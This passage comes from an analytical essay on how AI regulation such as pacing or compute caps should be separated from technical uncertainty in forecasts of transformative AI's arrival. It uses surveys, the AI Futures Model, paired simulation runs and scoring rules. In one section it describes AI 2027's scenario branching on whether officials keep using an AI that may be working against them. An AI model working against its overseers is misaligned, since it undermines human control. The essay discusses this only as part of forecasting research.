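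Other surveys collect forecasts of the date without isolating the effect of policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive and which factors will enable or block it. Their answers show which obstacles they take seriously, but measuring how far regulation moves their dates would also require forecasts with and without it, and that design raises its own problems of cause and effect.

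Survey medians can also change far more for other reasons. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey of AI researchers to 2047 in a similar 2023 survey. That 13-year change is almost twenty times the shift Oscar attributes to pacing. Comparing such surveys from before and after a new law would therefore not show whether the law delayed AI by eight months.

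The available forecasts differ in the event, the date of the forecast and what they assume about policy:

| Forecast | Event | Result | Treatment of a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Oscar, December 2026 | TED-AI | Median 7–9 months later than in the November forecasts | Adds the panel's delays |
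| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | Assumes no slowdown |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 | No separate estimate |

Only Oscar's calculation gives a number for the effect of pacing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says timelines would lengthen if companies or governments limited the pace, but doesn't estimate by how much. Mowshowitz also argues that a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

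### Policy when AI takes longer

If forecasters with long timelines are right, governments have much more time to act. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2048. That figure is out of date, because they answered before ChatGPT led many people to expect AI sooner.

Suppose that each year governments have a 10% chance of adopting a strong restriction. The chance that they adopt one by the start of 2028 is only about 12%, but by 2047 it is almost 90%, so a slowdown is much more likely to come in time if AI arrives in the 2040s. However, one extra year adds proportionally little to a two-decade forecast, and a restriction adopted in 2030 might lapse long before it mattered. It is also doubtful that the yearly chance would stay at 10%. If AI stays far from dangerous until the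 2040s, governments may see no reason to restrict it before then, and most of the extra years would add little to the chance of a restriction.

Timelines don't have to be that long for policy to have more time to take effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks TED-AI is unlikely that year and gives several reasons to discount the evidence from Anthropic. One is that METR measured progress in automating AI research, whereas TED-AI also has to master other kinds of work. Developers may find it hard to collect the data for that, and METR's findings are little help in estimating how long mastering that work would take.

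Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, so Anthropic's experiment compute has probably grown faster than before. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI assistance.

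Tadepalli thinks the estimate from Anthropic's informal staff polls, that AI makes people 12 times as productive, is too high. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute to use frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to each researcher working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, and the comparison also leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave.

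These arguments all point to a later TED-AI, but they differ on how much a compute cap would delay it. If extra experiment compute caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, capping that compute would slow AI research more than METR's reading suggests. If developers are mainly waiting for data from outside AI research, a cap would delay TED-AI by less, because they would have to wait for that data anyway.

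## How scenario forecasts separate policy from the technical trend

Two forecasters who agreed about every law and treaty could still publish dates years apart because they interpret the evidence from Anthropic differently. To show how a policy affects the date, a forecast has to separate technical disagreements from assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project has tried to do this with a model that holds policy fixed, a scenario that branches at a decision, and a plan compared with what would happen without it.

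### A model that holds policy fixed

The AI Futures Model uses projections of the leading company's compute and staff to estimate how fast AI would improve. It runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the dates from all the runs form the forecast. The spread of dates therefore comes from technical uncertainty. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

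To study a compute cap, someone could lower the projected compute, run the model again and compare the two sets of dates. The difference would be the cap's effect if a government adopted it, but the model doesn't estimate whether one would.

Policy can still affect the forecast through the forecasters' own adjustments to the model's results. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's result. If adjustments like these reflect even a vague expectation that governments will intervene, the forecast no longer excludes policy.

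The condition attached to the forecast dates has also changed. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assumed development as fast as technically feasible. Their November condition excludes only a "substantial" slowdown, so it allows small measures such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. This difference probably shifts the dates by weeks rather than months.

### A story that splits at a decision

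Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the "race" ending, they wrote a "slowdown" ending because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The two endings diverge in late 2027, when company and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them.

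The two versions are identical until the split, so a reader can see what that one decision changes. It changes the date very little. Both endings reach superintelligence by the end of 2028, and they differ mainly in who controls it.

The length of the delay in a branching scenario depends heavily on when its authors place the split. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in month 36, and a slowdown starting at the split halves the pace of progress. If the split comes in month 12, arrival moves to month 60, a delay of two years. If it comes in month 33, the same slowdown moves arrival only to month 39, a delay of three months.

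Authors have good reason to split a scenario at a choice that is dramatic and easy to picture, but a single split leaves out the many less dramatic moments when governments could also act. *AI 2027* follows a single path until late 2027, so it can't show what a law passed in 2026 would have done.

A branch doesn't show how likely either ending is, though readers may assume the odds are even. The authors wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a hopeful one. To include it in an overall forecast, someone would have to estimate the chance that events reach such a decision and the chance that the officials then slow down. If those were 30% and 40%, a six-month delay in the slowdown branch would add only about three weeks to the mean date.

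Scenarios also quickly become less probable as they add detail. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. Sarma and colleagues report that supporters value the method because it forces critics to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. I think both are right, but the sceptics' point matters more to anyone who uses the story to forecast a date.

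Researchers can check the shared part of the story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 33 months after the story was published. It would arrive in mid-2029 at 65% of that pace, or about the end of 2028 at 75%.

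The forecast date also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction. Using the median individual prediction instead, which was at 84% of the story's pace, would bring the date forward to mid-2028. With either method, the comparison tests only the technical part of the story. At most one of the endings can happen, so nobody will be able to observe the difference between them.

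### A plan compared with its alternative

*AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and made no recommendations, whereas *AI 2040* recommends a plan, called Plan A. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 under Plan A and in 2030 without a deal. Comparing the two outcomes helps readers work out what governments would have to do, in what order, and how much time they would gain, but it doesn't estimate how likely governments are to do it.

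The ten-year delay also depends on the technical forecast, because it is the gap between the date the plan sets and the date superintelligence is forecast to arrive without a deal. If that forecast moved two years earlier, to 2028, the same plan would appear to gain 12 years, as long as governments could start early enough. If they still signed the deal in 2029, as they do in the scenario, it would come too late to gain any time.

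### How far evidence and modelling move the dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026. The main reasons were all technical.

| Date | Main reason | Change in the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | A rebuilt model | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | New benchmark results | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) |
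| August 2026 | Two more forecasting methods | Automated Coder: mid-2028 to November 2027 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 to January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029 |

The December revision came mostly from modelling. With Lifland's median values, the old model automated coding in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

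- **Two years** from a smaller speed-up of research before AI fully automates coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and it also contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up.
- **One year** from new parameter values, mostly for the time horizon.
- **One year** from slower projected growth in compute and human labour.
- **One year** from counting experiment compute as an input to research.

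Only 0.6 years of this shift came from a benchmark trend that had been slower than expected. The rest came from changes in how the authors modelled AI progress. The year from slower compute and labour growth is especially hard to separate from the effect of policy, because a compute cap would change the forecast through the same input.

New data played a larger part in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used a new version of METR's measurements and results for three newer models, and cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this judgment brings the date forward by about six months.

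The November revision relied most on METR's report. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI made progress 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast.

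METR offers two explanations for why its estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

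The February 2027 median for a Superhuman AI Researcher is based on the few simulations that matched METR's findings, so it reflects atypical runs of the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this meant the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of those simulations.

The August post by Lifland and colleagues includes a simpler formula that shows how sensitive these dates are. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. If uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, then

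months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These values give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one value at a time.

| Value changed | Automated Coder | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 | |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys imply | November 2027 | 6 months earlier |
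| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 | 3.5 months later |
| Uplift now of 1.04, about the lowest Kokotajlo considers plausible | April 2030 | 23 months later |

Oscar estimates that pacing adds 7 to 9 months to the median, about the size of the differences in the middle of this table. Forecasting errors can be as large. In 2025, most forecasters on a panel that included Todd expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April, about eight months early. Some errors are far larger. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

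### Why large revisions can hide a real delay

A forecast revision is a change in what forecasters believe about when transformative AI will arrive, while a policy effect is a change in when it actually arrives. A revision can be measured by comparing forecasts from two different dates that assume the same policy, and a policy's expected effect by comparing two forecasts from the same date that assume different policies. The change in a published median from before a law to after it combines revisions with the law's expected effect.

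Suppose a government passes a law that will delay AI by eight months. A month later, new evidence moves the no-slowdown median 18 months earlier, about as far as Kokotajlo's moved in April. The overall median then moves only ten months earlier. The law appears to have failed or even to have sped AI up, although the median would have moved the full 18 months without it. It is just as easy to credit a law with a delay it didn't cause. A law with no effect, passed in December 2025, would have seemed to delay AI by three to five years.

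Averaging over more forecasters doesn't solve this, because they all react to the same evidence. Evidence that moves forecasts earlier can also make governments more likely to act. The METR findings became national news while people were already calling for a slowdown, as in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If governments slow AI down in response to alarming progress, a successful slowdown will often come after forecasts have moved sharply earlier.

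Tracking AI progress directly would avoid some of these problems, but Kinniment and colleagues found that this is getting harder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would practically give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because the cost of building longer tasks and timing people on them grows exponentially. If the measurements fail, a real slowdown could go unnoticed.

### Past trends already include past policy

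A trend line also reflects the policies in force while researchers collected the data. The time-horizon trend runs from 2019 to 2025, and the United States has been adding chip export controls since October 2022. METR's baseline for Anthropic, March 2024 to October 2025, falls entirely after those controls began.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose compute would double twice a year without a certain rule and 1.6 times a year with it, and that the rule applied for the last three of the six years in the data. The average is 1.8 doublings a year. If a milestone is 18 doublings away, the possible forecasts are:

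| Assumption | Years until the milestone |
| --- | --- |
| No rule | 9 |
| The rule stays | 11.25 |
| The six-year trend continues | 10 |
| The six-year trend, slowed by a further 20% for the rule | 12.5 |

The trend line already includes part of the rule's effect, but not all of it. A forecaster who treats the trend as free of policy and then subtracts the rule's full effect counts that part twice.

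Industry plans can also sustain a trend. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation. According to Sarma and colleagues, the American semiconductor industry later used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The falling price of compute, which AI forecasters extrapolate, therefore results partly from decades of coordinated planning.

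### What the RAND review says about scenarios

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That is sensible advice for deciding what to prepare for, but to choose between policies, an official also needs to know how much difference each one would make.

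The review mostly holds policy fixed. It assumes that current investment and progress continue, and it mentions regulation as one possible cause of a long stagnation, a scenario it doesn't explore. It attributes forecasters' disagreements to different views on whether current methods are sufficient, how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and how fast it improves after reaching human level. In these disagreements, forecasters mainly treat regulation as something that slows the use of AI, not its development.

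Sarma and colleagues also find that forecasts have moved earlier and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic ones has narrowed. The narrower gap is weaker evidence of growing certainty than it seems, because a range usually shrinks in years as the date gets closer. Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range for Automated Coder shrank from about 58 years in December 2025 to 43 in August 2026. But the 90th percentile went from nine times as far away as the median to 13 times, so the late tail grew relative to the median.

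Forecasters can also agree because they share the same mistakes. The review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and Todd found that almost everyone had been wrong in the same direction.

Sarma and colleagues think it matters little for most decisions whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2030. I disagree when the decision is about slowing AI down. A law that takes a year to pass and another to take effect could come too late if AI arrives in 2027 but still matter if it arrives in 2030.

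### Dividing up the uncertainty, as climate scientists do

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to the early days of climate projection. Climate scientists have since developed a standard way to separate policy from other sources of uncertainty. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), Hawkins and Sutton took temperature projections from 15 climate models under three scenarios for future emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each projection and divided the total variance into three parts:

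total variance = natural variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty.

Natural variability is how much temperatures fluctuate around the smooth curves. Model uncertainty is how much the models differ under the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty is how much the average projection differs between emissions scenarios. Natural variability and model uncertainty matter most in the first decades, and scenario uncertainty matters more towards the end of the century, because the effects of emissions take time to build up.

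The same method works on a simple AI forecast. Suppose two technical models are equally likely, one with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months and the other every seven months, and there is an even chance of a policy that halves the growth rate from month 24. The table shows how much the technical model and the policy each contribute to the variance in the cumulative number of doublings, leaving out random variation.

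| Years from now | Technical models | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% |

As in climate projections, the policy accounts for more of the uncertainty over longer periods. If AI reaches the milestone within three years, nearly all the uncertainty is technical, even though the policy would halve the rate of progress.

The comparison with climate fails in several ways. Hawkins and Sutton had no probabilities for the emissions scenarios, so they gave each the same weight. Their scenario uncertainty therefore partly reflects which scenarios they included. A forecast of AI's arrival date needs a probability for each scenario, because these probabilities greatly affect how much of the uncertainty comes from policy. If the policy in the table had a 10% chance instead of 50%, its share of the uncertainty after five years would fall from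 23% to 8%.

AI forecasters also have far fewer models than climate scientists, and a single group built several of the best known, so differences between the models understate the uncertainty. The rebuilt AI Futures Model, released within eight months of its predecessor, gives only a 9% chance that AI automates coding before the older model's median date. Climate scientists can also estimate natural variability from long temperature records, but transformative AI will first arrive only once, so there is no comparable record for estimating how much the date depends on luck.

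Finally, the method of Hawkins and Sutton adds the three parts of the variance as if they were independent. That is reasonable for the climate, since the choice of emissions scenario doesn't depend on which climate model is right. But AI policy probably depends on the technical trend, since fast progress can alarm governments into acting and slow progress can give them more time to act. If so, some of the variance comes from technology and policy jointly, and no calculation can assign it to only one of them.

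## How to design a forecast that shows a policy's effect

A forecaster can separate a policy's effect from that of technology by first specifying the policy, then estimating the arrival date with and without it under the same technical conditions. The example below does this for a cap on capabilities research, loosely based on the one Larsen and Dean proposed in November. Its dates and probabilities are invented.

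### Specify the policy and the milestone

| Item | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Milestone | TED-AI, whether or not the company releases it |
| Country | First arrival in an American company |
| Baseline policy | Rules and company commitments in force on 1 December 2026, and nothing new |
| Start date | 1 June 2027 |
| Strength | Each company may spend at most 15% of its compute on capabilities research |
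| Compliance | Every American company complies, and auditors check |
| Duration | 24 months |

The country matters because the cap applies only to American companies. If the cap delayed them by a year, a Chinese developer might reach TED-AI first, so the worldwide date would need a separate forecast.

Whether a company complies with the cap depends on how its research is classified. Larsen and Dean would count research towards the cap if it improves both safety and capabilities, but they admit that many cases are hard to classify. A forecaster could reasonably ask for a second estimate that assumes companies mislabel some of their research.

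The forecast also has to cover what happens when the rule ends, because chips that accumulate while it is in force can speed up research afterwards. Forethought estimates that if Plan A collapsed in 2033, the intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster. The example instead assumes that progress returns to its normal speed.

### Ask four questions

1. **When would TED-AI arrive with no new slowdown?** The example uses the skewed curve from the earlier calculation with the Swift Centre's delays, which has a median of 14 months. Months count from 1 December 2026, so the cap starts in month 6.
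2. **How likely is the cap to be in force on the start date?** The answer here is 30%.
3. **How long a delay would it cause?** A cut from 64% of compute, Larsen and Dean's illustrative figure, to 15% is slightly more than fourfold. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the cap halves the pace. TED-AI then arrives one month later for every month of work left on the start date, up to 12 months.
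4. **How do the answers depend on one another?** Fast progress alarms governments, so the cap has a 40% chance in futures where TED-AI would otherwise arrive before month 14, and a 20% chance in slower ones.

The answers give three forecasts, in months:

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival by end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 4.4 | 14.0 | 44.4 | 74% |
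| Cap certain | 4.4 | 22.0 | 56.4 | 55% |
| Overall | 4.4 | 15.8 | 47.5 | 70% |

The cap moves the median by eight months and the 90th percentile by twelve. It doesn't change the 10th percentile, because that date falls before the cap starts. The overall median moves by less than two months because the cap probably won't happen.

Answering the fourth question lowers the mean delay from 2.1 months to 1.6. The 2.1 figure comes from multiplying the seven months by which the cap would delay TED-AI on average by the 30% chance of adoption. It is too high because governments are most likely to adopt the cap in fast futures, where it has the least time to work.

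### Run both cases with the same technical draws

A technical draw is one set of values for the uncertain quantities in a model, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. To measure the effect of the cap, a modeller should run each draw twice, once with the cap and once without. Here are five draws from the example, in months:

| Draw | No cap | Cap | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
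| 2 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| 4 | 22 | 34 | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Mean | 18 | 25 | 7 |

The two columns of dates overlap heavily. Among the 25 possible combinations of a capped run and an uncapped run, TED-AI arrives earlier in the capped run in 9, even though the cap never brings it forward. The two runs in each pair differ only in the cap.

Pairing also makes the estimate much more precise. With these pairs, the standard error of the seven-month effect is 2.4 months. With separate draws for the two cases, it would be 10.4 months, and the modeller would need about 19 times as many runs to match the paired result. Whatever makes a draw slow without the cap also makes it slow with the cap, so the two results are correlated and most of the variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

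Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how much pairing runs by seed can narrow the interval around a policy's estimated effect. Sharma tested a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households, using 22 random seeds (the starting numbers from which a program generates its random draws) and two runs for each seed. In one set of runs, the income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. When Sharma treated the same runs as independent, it was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

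Using the same seed for both runs doesn't guarantee that the same events get the same random draws. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that doesn't work. The simulation makes one extra random draw to check whether the vaccine protects each recipient, which shifts every later draw. People then recover at different times and infect different contacts, even though the vaccine did nothing. A model that forecasts AI development would have the same problem if the capped run made an extra draw to decide whether a company cheats.

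Their solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event it belongs to, so that "difficulty of finding ideas in 2028" has the same value in both runs. They also describe a useful test of this pairing: run a policy that changes nothing, such as a cap with a limit of 100%. If the date changes, the pairing is broken, though an unchanged date doesn't prove that it works.

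Pairing helps less when a policy greatly changes the outcome. In a simulation of maternal health, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found that paired runs correlated less strongly for deaths, which the treatment prevented directly, than for births. Under a perfectly enforced ban until 2040, every run would give almost the same date, so the dates would hardly correlate with those from the paired runs without the ban. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

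With unlimited computing, a modeller could get a precise average delay without pairing, but only pairs show how the delay varies between futures. In the full example, the cap causes no delay in 17% of futures and the full 12 months in 39%, which you couldn't work out from the two separate distributions. Pairing can't correct a model's mistakes about what compute does.

### Why "the date if the cap passes" is not the cap's effect

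Suppose someone asks the forecaster in the example two simpler questions: when TED-AI will arrive if the cap passes, and when it will arrive if the cap doesn't pass. The correct medians are month 15.0 if it passes and month 16.1 if it doesn't. Comparing them makes the cap appear to bring TED-AI forward by about a month, although it delays TED-AI in most futures and speeds it up in none.

This happens because the cap is more likely to pass when AI is moving fast. Two thirds of the futures with a cap are fast ones, compared with 43% of those without one. News that the cap has passed is therefore evidence of rapid progress, and in this example that evidence moves the forecast earlier by more than the cap's delay moves it later.

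Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A if someone learns that B happened, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A if someone makes B happen. Conditional prediction markets, in which all bets are refunded unless a stated condition occurs, estimate P(A | B). Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a 2022 market that gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance otherwise. The no-fly zone might have caused some of that risk, but declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take other dangerous steps.

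A Congress willing to pass a cap might also tighten security rules or negotiate with China, so a forecast conditional on the cap would include the effects of those policies too.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the question. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same, so they didn't have to consider what would have led a government to act. Their example was a COVID-19 mask mandate, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying.

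A start date six months away makes this harder, because forecasters have to imagine how AI will look by then. They can give separate forecasts for fast and slow futures. In the example, the cap moves the median by 1.6 months in the fast futures and by 12 months in the slow ones, so both forecasts have the right sign. Nobody can directly observe which kind of future they are in, so the question would have to define the two cases by something measurable, such as the speed of research in May 2027. Dynomight dislikes this approach in general, because it works only if the forecaster controls for every common cause and for nothing that the policy changes.

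It can also help to ask about a policy that would pass before TED-AI arrives. If the question is whether TED-AI will arrive by 2029 given that a cap passes next month, TED-AI's arrival can't have caused the cap. But alarming progress could still lead to both the cap and an early arrival.

Deciding at random whether the cap takes effect solves the problem completely, because its adoption then reveals nothing about AI progress. The decision need not always be random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die, leaving the decision to chance if one chosen number comes up and cancelling the bets otherwise. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests a less disruptive option, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. This gives a sound estimate of what happens without a change, but the estimate of what happens with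 one may still be biased.

A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to impose a national cap on AI research. A regulator could more plausibly randomise which companies come under the cap first. That would show how the cap affects a company's research, but not how it affects when transformative AI arrives in the country, because companies learn from one another.

The closest natural substitute is a policy adopted almost by accident. Hanson's version is a market that pays out only if an election is extremely close, since the winner is then nearly random. According to Overcoming Bias' *Conditional close election markets*, the margin was below 1% of the vote in six of 57 American presidential elections. For the cap, forecasters could estimate when transformative AI would arrive if the bill passes by one vote, and when it would arrive if the bill fails by one vote. But a law that passes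 so narrowly may not last, so they would estimate the effect of an unusually fragile cap.

Researchers can also compare forecasts made just before and after a surprise vote. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) discusses how to combine prediction markets with event studies, which measure how prices react to news. If a vote raised the chance of the cap from 30% to 90% in a day, and the mean forecast date moved 4.2 months later, the implied delay from the cap would be 4.2 / 0.6 = 7 months. This assumes the vote revealed nothing else about AI or the government's plans.

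Hanson and Dynomight disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and only the coin with the higher price is flipped. Bettors pay more for B because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price falls, B isn't flipped, and the bettors get their money back. When someone ran this experiment, people bid B far above A.

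Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, that this bias arises only if new information appears after the market sets its prices but before the decision. He proposes using prices from just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. That is convincing for a company board that can decide at a set hour, but it doesn't help with a forecast published in December about a law that might pass in June, because lawmakers will see six more months of AI news. For a timeline forecast, the best approach is to ask directly about an imposed cap, with separate answers for fast and slow progress.

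### Scoring a condition that never occurs

If no cap passes, nobody will ever find out when TED-AI would have arrived with one. The forecast probability of adoption can still be scored on 1 June 2027, and the no-cap dates can be scored when TED-AI arrives, provided no other slowdown intervenes.

The rule for scoring percentiles has to reward an honest range, as the pinball loss does. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 points for each month that TED-AI arrives after the forecast date and 0.1 points for each month that it arrives before. If the forecast 90th percentile is 44.4 months, the penalty is 5.0 points for arrival in month 50 and 2.4 points for arrival in month 20. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the date by which they believe TED-AI is 90% likely to have arrived.

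Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for forecasts about the case that doesn't happen. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams and score each person by how closely their answers match the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to try hard and be accurate, their best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions with known answers, such as stock prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to be scored against the truth, scored against a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or not scored at all. On median forecasts, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unscored group. On the full set of percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the truth. But that comparison used the squared distance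 of every percentile from the outcome, which rewards people for putting their percentiles close together, so it is weak evidence of whether reciprocal scoring produces good ranges.

They then asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters to estimate American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly by median lives saved, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was only 0.60 when the policies were ranked by the 25th percentile of lives saved. Forecasters can therefore agree about the middle of a forecast but disagree about its tails, where a cap on AI research may have its largest effect.

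Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging ways to reduce risk. AI timelines are a difficult case for this method because almost everyone has recently underestimated progress, as Todd found, and a forecaster who expected faster progress than the other team would lose points for saying so.

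### Test the forecast before the milestone arrives

The cap can delay TED-AI only by reducing research compute, which slows research and therefore the growth of capabilities. A forecaster can predict research compute, the pace of research and the growth of capabilities, both with and without the cap. The figures below are illustrations for 1 December 2027, six months after the cap starts.

| Measure | No cap | Cap |
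| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | 64% | 15% |
| Research speed compared with the historical rate | 2 times | 1 time |
| Points gained on a capability index since June | 10 | 5 |

The first measure would be available soonest, from the companies' audited disclosures. If the share didn't fall, companies would be breaking the rule. If it fell but research hardly slowed, either companies had relabelled their research or compute mattered less than the forecaster thought. An auditor could investigate by checking a random sample of jobs. In all these cases, the forecaster should shorten the estimated delay without waiting for TED-AI.

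Research speed is closer to what matters but much harder to measure. METR estimates that Anthropic's research is moving at 2 times its historical rate, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same proportional error, the estimate for a company slowed to its historical rate might fall anywhere from 0.65 to 1.5. The two ranges barely overlap, so one assessment would probably detect a halving of research speed. It would be very unlikely to detect a cap that slowed research by a fifth.

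For the capability index, the AI Futures Project suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index with some private benchmarks added, which would make it harder for companies to game. Time horizons are another check. If the cap also slowed the growth of research compute, the growth of time horizons would slow proportionally under Whitfill and colleagues' model.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence should lead officials to reconsider. Two of their examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If AI reached either milestone before June 2027, the forecaster should give the fast futures more probability, which would raise the chance of a cap and reduce the delay expected from it.

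### Common faults

Most mistakes in a forecast of this kind leave visible signs in the results.

| Fault | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The policy assumption is unstated | The forecaster can't say whether a new cap would change the published date |
| The forecast counts a slowdown twice | The no-cap case already uses slower compute growth or a vague allowance for regulation |
| The forecaster treats adoption as certain | The overall forecast is the same as the forecast with the cap |
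| The start date is missing | The cap delays futures in which TED-AI arrives before it starts |
| One average delay stands in for the whole range | The cap moves every percentile by the same number of months |
| The milestone and the rule cover different countries | A cap on American companies delays the worldwide date by the full amount, however close China is |
| The forecaster mistakes a conditional date for an effect | The cap seems to speed AI up, or its effect changes greatly when fast and slow futures are separated |
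| The two cases use different technical draws | The estimated effect changes sign with a new seed, or a 100% cap moves the date |
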